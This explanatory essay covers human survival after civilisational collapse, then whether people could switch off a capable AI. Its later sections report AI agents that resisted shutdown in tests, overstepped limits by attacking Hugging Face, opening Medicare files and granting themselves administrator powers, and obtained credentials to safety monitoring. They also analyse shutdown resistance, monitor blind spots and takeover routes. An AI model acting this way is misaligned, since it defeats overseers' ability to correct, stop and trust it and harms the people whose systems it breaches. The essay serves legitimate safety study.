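Other species have recovered from very low numbers. Hunters nearly wiped out the northern elephant seal over about six generations, and *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* traces the effects in seals living today. Rodriguez mentions a group of 40 tigers that repopulated, though with a lot of human help. One commenter on her analysis noted that her range accounts only for genetic variety, while the usual definition of a viable population also accounts for disasters and chance. Including those risks would raise the number.

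### Past bottlenecks

Our ancestors may have come close to these numbers. Hu and colleagues (2023) used the genomes of living people to estimate that the human line fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 900,000 years ago. Such methods work because people in a small population share recent ancestors, which leaves a pattern in their descendants' DNA. Critics argue that Hu and colleagues' method could produce this result even if the population never fell so low.

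Very old bottlenecks are hard to tell from errors. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* (2020), which used a different method, found an apparent bottleneck 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago but judged it a likely artefact, partly because dates that old are inaccurate. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) supports a milder decline at about the time Hu and colleagues propose. Assuming a sudden fall in population from 100,000 to 10,000, it found that a date of 980,000 years ago fitted the data best. The evidence is firmer for a later bottleneck among the ancestors of people outside Africa. It was narrowest about 60,000 years ago, according to *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations*.

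All these figures are effective population sizes. An effective size is the number of breeding adults in an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate as the real one. The real population is usually larger, so even if Hu and colleagues are right, more than 1,280 people may have been alive. Unlike most survivors of a modern catastrophe, those people had also learned from childhood how to live off the land around them.

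### Whether collapse would lead to extinction

Rodriguez considers three catastrophes, each severe enough to cause civilisational collapse, and asks whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She mostly leaves aside the possibility of a second catastrophe. Her survivor numbers assume a starting population of eight billion.

| Share killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
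|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major destruction and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Destruction, a more severe winter and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez's argument begins with the grace period, Lewis Dartnell's term in *The Knowledge* for the time during which survivors can live on food, fuel and tools left over from before the collapse. She estimates that supplies would last several months to a year for billions of people, and between a year and a decade for 800 million, even if the war destroyed more than half of the supplies. For 800,000 people, the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, though much of the food would spoil first.

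Survivors would then have to feed themselves. Rodriguez takes seriously the objection that European explorers starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 members of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. She replies that modern survivors would have knives, lighters and libraries, and she found almost everything the explorers had needed to know in a popular survival handbook. But people who have read how to hunt a seal may still be unable to catch one. Her stronger reply is that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming.

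She expects violence to kill a great many people while food is short, then subside once the survivors have enough to eat. Commenters objected that people also fight for revenge or because they fear being attacked first. Those motives do start wars, but killing every member of a scattered population with ordinary weapons would still be very hard.

Some commenters thought Rodriguez too pessimistic. One doubted that killing half of humanity would cause a collapse, since half as many people need half as much food and could work the best half of the farmland. Another read "very unlikely" as a chance of 1 to 10 per cent and thought that too high for a world with 800 million survivors, about as many people as were alive in 1750. A third replied that food, water and power could fail if workers stayed at home during a severe pandemic.

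### Many groups, one fate?

Rodriguez relies heavily on survivors living in many separate places. If *n* groups each have a probability *q* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. Suppose 800,000 people live in 80 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the highest figure Rodriguez would accept, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 4,600. If each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction rises to 45 per cent.

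The chance of extinction depends heavily on whether the groups' fates are independent. If each of the 80 groups independently has a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is about 1 in 4,600. Adding a 5 per cent chance of something that dooms nearly every group at once, such as a disease that persists in wild animals, raises the chance of extinction to about 1 in 20, even though the risk to any one group is still hardly more than 90 per cent. Rodriguez acknowledges that a nuclear winter would affect every group and that any such link makes her calculation too optimistic. Shared dangers are therefore a stronger objection to her conclusion than reasons why a typical group would fail.

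Groups could also fail one by one over many generations. If each of the 80 groups had a 20 per cent chance of dying out in every generation, and nobody resettled the empty places, the chance that all of them would be gone after 500 years would be about 40 per cent. If the risk to each group were 5 per cent a generation, the chance of losing them all would be negligible. Survival therefore depends on whether groups become safer as they learn to farm, and on whether successful ones grow and send out settlers.

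Very small groups would need to find each other, because their children would need partners from outside the group. If the 800,000 survivors were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, Rodriguez calculates that each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. That would be easy for people with cars, radios or fires on hilltops, at least where no ocean lay between them. After a pandemic, though, they might be afraid to meet, because strangers could carry the disease. Rodriguez thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all keep apart for a generation.

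Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 survivors. This range is far above her minimum viable population because so few people would be scattered and exposed to bad luck. A few thousand people living together on good land might well survive, but the same number in small bands on several continents probably would not. Her estimate also supports the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's decision to count a fall below 5,000 people as extinction.

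### Starting industry again

Would the descendants of surviving farmers or foragers regain modern technology? Farming would probably come back quickly. People invented it separately in several parts of the world after the last ice age, and survivors would start with crops that farmers had improved over thousands of years. Some modern varieties may do badly without artificial fertiliser and pesticides, but seed vaults hold older ones. Rodriguez, drawing on Dartnell's book, explains that survivors could get potassium from wood ash, nitrogen from manure and phosphorus from crushed bones. With crop rotation and decent ploughs, one farm worker could support five other people, freeing them for other jobs.

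Survivors would find metal more easily than earlier societies did, because people have already mined and refined enormous amounts of it. Blacksmiths could make tools from the steel in cars and buildings for a long time before anyone had to open a mine.

Much useful knowledge would survive as well, since the most valuable facts tend to be widely known. Many people know that germs cause disease, for example, though few can operate on a brain. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Rodriguez says she would expect to lose some essential skills outright only at around 99.99 per cent mortality. Small groups can keep losing skills after that, because a teacher with few pupils may have none who becomes as good. At least one group in Tasmania is said to have lost the ability to make fire. Surviving examples of a technology don't always help people recover it, either. Roman concrete buildings stood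 where people could see them for centuries, but according to Rodriguez nobody made modern use of the material until about 1800.

Industry is harder to predict than farming because it has begun only once. Rodriguez discusses two earlier periods that some historians think came close, in the Roman Empire and in China under the Song dynasty. Others think Britain needed a rare combination of coal, colonies, high wages and a culture of invention. As a starting point, she assumes that a farming society would wait 10,000 years on average for the right conditions. If they are equally likely to arise in any year, the chance of still waiting after *t* years is

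e<sup>−*t*/10,000</sup>

so the chance of industry within 500 years is only about 5 per cent. But survivors would have books, tools and the knowledge that industry is possible, and she guesses that these would speed things up by a factor of between 3 and 90. The chance within 500 years is then somewhere between 14 and 99 per cent. A range that wide hardly narrows the question.

Fuel is the most obvious obstacle. Britain industrialised with coal that miners could reach using simple tools, and people have since burned much of the coal and oil that was easiest to get. What is left often lies deep underground or under the sea. Survivors might still find enough to start again. If 99 per cent of people died, existing mines and wells would hold 100 times as much fuel per person as they do now, though open pits would flood and survivors would need pumps and refineries to use the oil.

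Survivors could also do without coal for many purposes. Smiths smelted iron with charcoal long before they used coal, and rivers can turn mills and generators. Wiblin and Harris mention that people in Bosnia made electricity during the war there by putting car engines in rivers. Wood would be plentiful at first. The world has about four billion hectares of forest, or roughly 50 hectares each for 82 million people, compared with half a hectare each today. But wood is bulky and grows slowly, so a charcoal economy could not expand as Britain's coal economy did. A shortage of coal therefore seems more likely to delay industry, perhaps by centuries, than to prevent it.

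### What history can and can't tell us

The Black Death is the most encouraging historical case. It killed between 23 and 60 per cent of Europeans, and Europe was doing reasonably well again within a few hundred years. The survivors had up to twice as much land and property each, workers could demand higher wages, and some historians think these wages helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. But the plague left fields, animals and buildings intact, and most survivors already knew how to farm. It also did not cool the climate, and it killed far too few people to show what would happen if 99 per cent died.

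European diseases may have killed 90 per cent of the people in some parts of the Americas, which is closer to the scale of the catastrophes considered here. But conquest followed, so it is hard to tell how the survivors would have managed alone. In Hiroshima, where the bomb destroyed or badly damaged about 90 per cent of the buildings, trains ran again on about the second day, but the rest of Japan could send help.

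Written records of older collapses come mostly from emperors, nobles and other literate people, who had the most to lose, according to *The people's history of collapse*, a post about Luke Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse*. Ordinary farmers may have suffered less than these records suggest. That is less reassuring today, because far fewer people could go back to a family farm if the cities failed.

### Setbacks on the way back

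Rodriguez's draft puts the chance of regaining technological civilisation at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. She estimates that rebuilding would take from about 100 to 33,000 years, and assumes a 1 in 870,000 chance each year that some natural disaster kills everyone first. The result is high because even 33,000 years is short compared with the average wait of 870,000 years for such a disaster.

The calculation's main weakness is its assumption that survivors will eventually recover if nothing kills them. A 10 per cent chance that they never can would matter far more than the risk from asteroids. Rodriguez now thinks stagnation is more likely than she first did, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Her figures also have little independent support. Dartnell supervised the draft, which draws heavily on research and conversations with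 him and with Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*. The philosopher William MacAskill, author of *What We Owe the Future*, gave guidance on the wider project. Agreement among these four would therefore be weaker evidence than it might seem.

A second disaster could also strike before the population had regrown. Three disasters that each killed 99 per cent of the people then alive would leave 82 million, then 820,000, then 8,200, which is close to the lower end of the range where Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes the more likely outcome. Natural disasters on that scale are so rare that three in quick succession would be an extraordinary coincidence, but one war can lead to another. Rodriguez doubts that people who could not restore a power grid could use nuclear weapons, but a commenter on her analysis argued that survivors might get weapons working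 again before they had rebuilt treaties, courts or a chain of command. This would be especially dangerous if nearly everyone left was in one region, such as Australia.

Recovery also brings back the ability to cause another collapse. Let *p* be the chance that a collapsed civilisation recovers, and *c* the chance that a recovered one collapses again before it finds a way to stay safe. The chance of eventually reaching safety is then

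*p*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *pc*)

Suppose survivors have a 97 per cent chance of rebuilding civilisation after each collapse (*p*), and each rebuilt civilisation has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing again (*c*). The chance that humanity eventually builds a civilisation that lasts is then 94 per cent. If *c* is 90 per cent, that chance falls to 76 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because each new civilisation would start with less coal and oil than the one before.

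Finally, the survivors might regain modern technology but build a permanently worse world with it. Rodriguez leaves this possibility out of her estimates, and measuring recovery only by population and technology would miss it. One commenter worried that people who live by scavenging have more use for weapons than for factories, which favours local warlords over anyone who wants to make things. A society that began under warlords might still be ruled that way as it grew. The memory of a catastrophe might instead make people more careful, and there is little evidence either way. But if a collapse made a lasting tyranny ten percentage points more likely, that increase would be over three times the 3 per cent chance of never recovering in Rodriguez's most pessimistic estimate.

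## Whether a capable machine would let itself be switched off

Caves's third premise is that people can unplug machines that "exceed us and decide they can live without us", as he put it in Scientific American. A machine that exceeded people in every kind of thinking could still need them to run power stations and replace worn-out parts, which would give it a strong reason to keep some of them alive. Caves has in mind a machine that no longer needs people for such work.

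### What a machine would need in order to kill everyone

In 2025 Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team thought people were too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for an AI to kill them all. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

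They considered three ways an AI might cause human extinction. They found that nuclear weapons would not be enough, for much the same reasons that support Caves's first premise. They could not rule out disease, but an AI that spread one would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

The third route was to heat the planet deliberately with greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. RAND called this "a true extinction threat" that could refute the hypothesis, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), though it was unclear what an AI would contribute. This route also exposes a gap in Caves's second premise, because ordinary climate change would leave habitable land but heating intended to make the Earth uninhabitable might not.

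The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
- control of the physical systems that the plan depends on, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough that nobody stops it
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

An AI that lacked any of these would fail. Vermeer adds that somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

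Machines' need for human maintenance is probably the best protection people have today. If a disease killed most of the people who run power grids and data centres, the machines would stop before they could find the survivors. This protection probably won't last 500 years, because companies have ordinary commercial reasons to build robots that can mine, make repairs and generate power by themselves. The need for a machine to have extinction as a goal is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine that started with some other goal could come to seek extinction as a means, for example to stop people from switching it off.

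Critics of the study reply that an AI could take control without killing many people. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Conquerors usually win by showing enough strength that their opponents give up. An AI that won this way could cause extinction later, by any method it chose, and could take centuries to do so.

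The critics are right that an AI that already ruled eight billion people might not face the difficulty of killing them all in one campaign. But they still have to explain how it would come to rule them, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was able to occupy their country. The objection brings Caves's deadline forward, because people would have to unplug the machine before it took control, possibly long before it killed anybody.

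### From Turing to Caves

The idea of cutting the power is almost as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing raised it in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, which Gonçalves (2023) quotes at length in *Irony with a Point*. Turing conceded that we might keep thinking machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then we should feel greatly humbled as a species. IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* reads the remark as a joke with some common sense in it, while Gonçalves argues that Turing's irony had a serious point. Turing did not claim, on either reading, that the method would work.

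In another talk that year, Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose people destroyed their machines to prevent this. He thought that if machines ever overtook us, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. Scientific American's 500 years cover about half of that period.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, was more worried. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that people will always be able to interfere with a machine because they made it. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He warned that with a machine that works faster than we can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

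Wiener also thought that people want an intelligent machine, as slaveholders wanted a slave, to be clever enough to help and obedient enough to do as it is told, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves in Rome must often have ended up directing their less intelligent masters. The comparison is imperfect, because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order, whereas people choose what a machine is for. But Wiener saw that a purpose people choose can still harm them. A bottle factory that a machine runs for maximum output could bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. If we can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

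By the time Caves gave his answer in 2016, researchers were trying to design machines that would accept interruption. The World Economic Forum's *Now scientists are building a ‘kill switch’ for Artificial Intelligence* describes a paper from that year by Google's DeepMind and Oxford University about a "red button" for stopping machines that learn from rewards. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward for each room it finishes, and its operator often stops it in one corridor. The robot gets fewer rewards there, so it may learn to avoid the corridor or to stop the operator from reaching the button.

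"Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, showed that some common learning methods already keep a machine from learning to avoid interruption, and that others can be adapted to do the same. The result is useful, but it covers only what a machine learns from past interruptions. A machine that can plan might work out that it has an off switch, and how the switch would affect its plans, before anyone had used it.

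For unplugging to work, four things have to be true:

- The machine does not resist.
- People notice the danger in time.
- They can reach every copy of the machine.
- They are willing to act.

Resistance to being switched off comes first because it affects all the others. A machine that resists may hide what it is doing, copy itself or persuade people to leave it alone.

### Why staying on helps with almost any goal

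A machine that doesn't fear death may still have an instrumental reason to resist being switched off, meaning that staying on helps it reach another goal. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for testing how AI models respond to shutdown requests, traces this argument to Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), among other works. Russell's example is a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do that while switched off, so it has a reason to stay on until it has fetched the coffee.

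Suppose finishing a task is worth *V* by the machine's own goal, and leaving it unfinished is worth nothing. There is a probability *p* that people will switch the machine off first, and it can reliably prevent this at a cost of *c*. Preventing it pays if

*pV* > *c*

If finishing the task is worth 100 to a machine and there is a 5 per cent chance of shutdown, the machine stands to lose 5 on average. It therefore gains by disabling the switch if doing so sacrifices less than 5 of that value. The calculation doesn't depend on the task, so a machine looking for a cure for a disease has the same reason to stay on as one trying to win a war.

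Alex Turner and colleagues made the argument more precise in 2021 by counting goals. In a simple version, a machine can be off, or it can stay on and bring about any one of 999 other outcomes. If every ranking of the 1,000 outcomes is equally likely, being off comes top in only 1 case in 1,000, and in the rest the machine does better by staying on. The count does not give the probability that a real machine would resist, because developers don't pick goals at random and try to train machines to behave well. It only shows that developers can't rely on luck to produce a machine that is willing to be switched off.

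The main objection is that all this assumes a machine that pursues goals. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the argument is conditional and does not imply that every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. A chess program plays far better than any human but does not try to protect its power supply. Its goal concerns only the position on the board, it has no information about its power supply, and it can only make chess moves. A machine has an instrumental reason to stay on only if its goal depends on what happens after shutdown. To act on that reason, it must also be able to recognise that people might switch it off and to influence whether they do.

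This objection is a good reply to anyone who says that intelligence alone makes a machine dangerous, but it doesn't help Caves much. He was describing machines that *decide* they can live without us, and a machine that decides this already has goals of some kind. The objection does support a different kind of optimism, that people may never build such machines. But over 500 years they seem likely to, because a machine that can carry out a long task alone is more useful than one that only answers questions. Vermeer notes that developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous.

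Even a machine whose only goal is to obey orders could have a reason to avoid being switched off. It would stop when told to, because that is an order. But if its goal were to obey as many orders as possible, it could obey more if nobody told it to stop, so it might try to prevent people from giving that order.

*ShutdownMod* reports that some AI models tested in 2025 and 2026 interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. It also warns that fixed test scenarios can leak into later models' training data, which makes the results of repeated tests harder to trust.

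### The off-switch game

Russell thinks machines would accept shutdown if they were unsure what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues turned this idea into a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). A robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing human control, switch itself off, which has a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait for a human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever the human wants, but does not know whether the human would like this action.

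Suppose there is a probability of 0.8 that the action is worth +10 to the human and a probability of 0.2 that it is worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits, and the human reliably allows good actions and stops bad ones, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better to wait for the human's decision, because the human will veto a bad action and allow a good one. The robot therefore gains by leaving its off switch alone, even though nobody has ordered it to.

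Real people make mistakes. Suppose the human gets the decision wrong with probability *e*, stopping good actions and allowing bad ones equally often. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

Waiting is worth more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. If the human is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 2, so the robot does better to act without asking.

Two thirds of the loss from these mistakes comes from stopping good actions. Suppose a nervous operator never allows a bad action but also stops more than half of the good ones. Waiting is then worth less than 4, and the robot again does better by bypassing the operator. People who switch the robot off at every alarm would therefore weaken its reason to leave them in control.

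The robot's own confidence matters even more. The table keeps the values of +10 and −20 but varies the probability that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 − 12*e* | 33% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11*e* | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01*e* | 0.2% |
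| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting for a human's approval. A perfect human would let it go ahead, and any other human might stop it by mistake. The same is true of a machine with a fixed goal of its own, such as making as many bottles as possible. It already knows how much the action serves that goal, so a human veto can only reduce the number of bottles.

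*The Off-Switch Game* therefore shows that a machine can have a reason of its own to accept shutdown, but only under demanding conditions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the assumptions behind this result. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Giving a machine that aim is a difficult open problem, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, and a machine that already had it would be much less of a threat.

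The robot's uncertainty may not last either. As it watches what people approve of, it becomes surer of what they want and moves down the table. If it has learned correctly, this does little harm, because it will do what people want anyway. But if it has become sure of something false, it will have little reason to wait for approval when people need to stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. A machine more capable than us might conclude, perhaps correctly, that we make more mistakes than it does.

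### Why obedience is hard to build in

Engineers could instead try to give a machine preferences about the switch itself. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this in 2015 and called a machine that accepts correction "corrigible". According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they wanted such a machine to stop on request, to avoid deceiving people, and to tend to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break.

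The obvious method is to reward the machine for shutting down, but it is hard to choose the right reward. Suppose carrying on with its work is worth 10 to the machine. If shutdown is worth less than 10, the machine has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 12, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by frightening them. If shutdown is worth exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to use resources to repair a broken button or to make sure that any new machines it builds have one. Researchers call making the two values equal utility indifference, and Soares and colleagues found that it meets some of their requirements but not all.

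Another idea is to penalize evading shutdown so heavily that no task could be worth it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), an article on the law and governance of stopping AI systems, quotes a paper in which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon argue that the penalty should be "infinitely larger" than the value of any task. A valuable enough task would outweigh any finite penalty. But almost anything a machine does might slightly change the chance that it evades a future shutdown, and an infinite penalty would make every such change matter more than the work, so the machine could end up attending to nothing else.

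The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved three theorems that generalise the difficulty. He wants a machine that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. *The Law of Stop* reports his finding that machines meeting seemingly modest conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

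One of those conditions is that the machine's preferences are complete. For any two outcomes, it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equally good. Suppose a machine makes bottles and prefers making 1,001 to making 1,000. If it regards being switched off as exactly as good as making 1,000 bottles, it must prefer making 1,001 bottles to being switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself whenever it expects to make 1,001. If it regards being switched off as exactly as good as making 1,001 bottles, it has a reason to get itself switched off whenever it expects to make only 1,000. A machine that was indifferent to being switched off in both cases would also have to be indifferent between making 1,000 bottles and making 1,001, which would make it useless for making bottles.

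Thornley also shows that patience makes the problem worse. Suppose a machine produces one unit of value a day, and people will switch it off tomorrow unless it gives up five units today to prevent them. If it considers only the next three days, it will let them, because staying on would gain it at most three units. But if it considers the next hundred days, it will give up the five units to stay on. Yet people will want patient machines, because work such as designing a medicine or building a railway takes years to produce results.

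These theorems do not rule out a safe machine, but a designer who wants one has to give up at least one of the conditions, and Thornley gives up completeness.

### Preferences that ignore length of life

He proposes that a machine should have preferences only between lives of the same length. It would prefer making 1,001 bottles in a year to making 1,000, but it would have no preference between running for a year and running for a day, however many bottles it made in either.

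Having no preference in this sense is different from regarding two things as equally good. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may be unable to rank them, even if the law career pays an extra £100 a year. If they had thought the two careers exactly equal, the extra £100 would have led them to prefer law. Thornley wants machines to lack a preference between shorter and longer lives in this way, so that a small improvement to either doesn't give them a reason to interfere with the switch.

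Suppose a machine will run for either one day or two, and can spend one unit of value on disabling its switch.

| Choice | Value if it runs for one day | Value if it runs for two days | Chance of a second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Disable the switch | 4 | 9 | 100% |

An ordinary machine picks the option with the higher expected value. Leaving the switch alone is worth 7.5 and disabling it is worth 9, so it disables the switch. Thornley's machine compares one-day lives only with one-day lives, and two-day lives only with two-day lives. Leaving the switch alone is better in both comparisons, by 5 to 4 and by 10 to 9, so the machine does not disable it. It does not count the higher chance of a second day, which is the only benefit of disabling the switch.

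One objection is that a machine with such gaps could be led into clearly foolish choices. It might swap a year in which it makes 1,001 bottles for being switched off, since it has no preference between them, and then swap that for a year in which it makes 1,000, which it likes less than what it started with. The usual answer is that the machine can avoid this loss by following a rule never to choose something worse than an option it has already turned down. The designer then has to make sure the machine follows the rule.

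A more serious objection comes from *Corrigibility Transformation*, which argues that the method can make machines perform worse and does not guarantee that they accept correction. The machine treats even a tiny chance of still running after a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose operators order a machine to stop tonight, with a one in a million chance that the order fails, and the machine could give up one unit today to gain 100 tomorrow. An ordinary machine would reject that trade because tomorrow's gain is so unlikely. Thornley's machine ignores that probability and calculates only that the trade makes a one-day life worse by 1 and a two-day life better by 99. If it gives the two comparisons equal weight, it will make the trade and spend its last day preparing for a day when its operators want it switched off.

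*Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts shutdown. Unlike the result in *The Off-Switch Game*, this method does not require the machine to already share human aims.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops Thornley's requirement that a machine never try to cause its own shutdown, because we might want a machine to ask people to switch it off if its actions were about to lead to catastrophe. It also requires machines to accept shutdown in specified circumstances rather than always, since different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. This is more realistic, but somebody has to list the circumstances correctly.

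All these designs also depend on engineers' ability to give a machine the preferences they choose. Modern AI systems learn from data and rewards, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that the objectives they learn may differ from those their designers intended. A theorem about a machine that has preferences only between lives of the same length does not apply to one that has learned to imitate such preferences during training and behaves differently afterwards.

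A machine without these safeguards might still accept shutdown if it expected resistance to fail. Suppose its task is worth 100 and there is a 5 per cent chance that people will switch it off before it finishes. Cooperating is then worth 95. If people always switch off a machine that resists unsuccessfully, resisting is worth 100 times its chance of success. The machine does better to cooperate unless it has more than a 95 per cent chance of succeeding. While it depends on people for electricity and repairs, its chance will usually be much lower.

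This protects people from a machine weaker than they are, but the protection disappears in the situation Caves describes. A machine that can live without us has a much better chance of winning. Once people have firmly decided to switch it off for good, the machine gains nothing by cooperating, so even a 1 per cent chance of successful resistance is worth taking. Such a machine could accept minor interruptions for years and still resist the first attempt to shut it down permanently.

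## Whether people could and would switch machines off in time

Even if a machine doesn't resist, somebody has to notice the danger, reach every copy of the machine and be willing to switch it off.

### Noticing in time

Developers can watch a machine far more closely than the police can watch a criminal. They can record what it does on their computers, and many AI models write out their reasoning in words before they act. A second program can check that reasoning and alert staff to anything dangerous.

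An incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how people can notice too late. From 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own), some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack only on 20 July, a day after an alert about suspicious activity on its network, as it explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

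People at OpenAI had seen warning signs well before the attack. In late May, one team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to more suspicious activity, but those on call decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July, the company opened a security incident, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board, and the tests resumed.

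The other incident happened in June, when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI did not learn of it until August.

OpenAI's explanation of the July attack is fairly encouraging for Caves. The company already had programs that read its models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and OpenAI eventually wants to make shutdown fully automatic in such cases. But the estimate of more than a day's warning is the company's own, and it is for a system already improved using lessons from the incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be harder to spot.

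Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic, an AI developer, ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each attack had even a one in four chance of being caught on each run, only about two of the 40 would be expected to escape all ten. The monitoring must therefore have had blind spots, and running the same checks more often would not remove them.

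Neither OpenAI incident threatened humanity's survival. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well in a test, some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI could stop the test because it was running on the company's own computers. A plan to kill everyone would also take much longer than three days, giving people more chances to notice it. But a machine with such a plan would have a strong reason to hide it. According to Axios, the agents obtained credentials for part of OpenAI's security monitoring, which a machine trying to stay hidden might use to interfere with the alarms.

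People may also notice an attack without realising that a machine is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, run four times by RAND in 2025, in which players advised the American president during a crisis. About a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. The players first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents were acting on their own and spreading around the world.

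Until they knew who was responsible, the players struggled to choose a response. If China had attacked, they wanted to treat it as an act of war and prepare for fighting around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had attacked, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The organisers withheld the attacker's identity, so we can't infer from the exercise how often real officials would be in doubt. But it does show the danger of guessing wrong, since a government might confront the country whose help it needed. The players also found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

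### Reaching every copy

The largest AI models run on specialised chips in data centres that use enormous amounts of power. These data centres are hard to hide, limited in number, and still need people to maintain them. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, notes that if authorities can identify specific targets, they could cut the power to a group of data centres or a whole region. This is close to what Caves meant by unplugging.

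Governments might even be able to stop copies they can't find. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence, Axios reports. A rogue copy would stop when its chip's licence ran out. Versions of this technology exist, but engineers would have to make them much harder to tamper with, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to put the mechanism in every such chip. It would not stop copies running on chips already in use without it.

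An AI can be hard to switch off because it can run in many places at once. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. Most of those programs are too weak to threaten anyone. But OpenAI expects open-source models to match its July agents soon, and a developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

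Stopping one machine can also leave behind access that another can use. On 19 July, according to Axios, a second OpenAI model in a separate test found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator powers. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its work. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but credentials that nobody knows about are hard to block.

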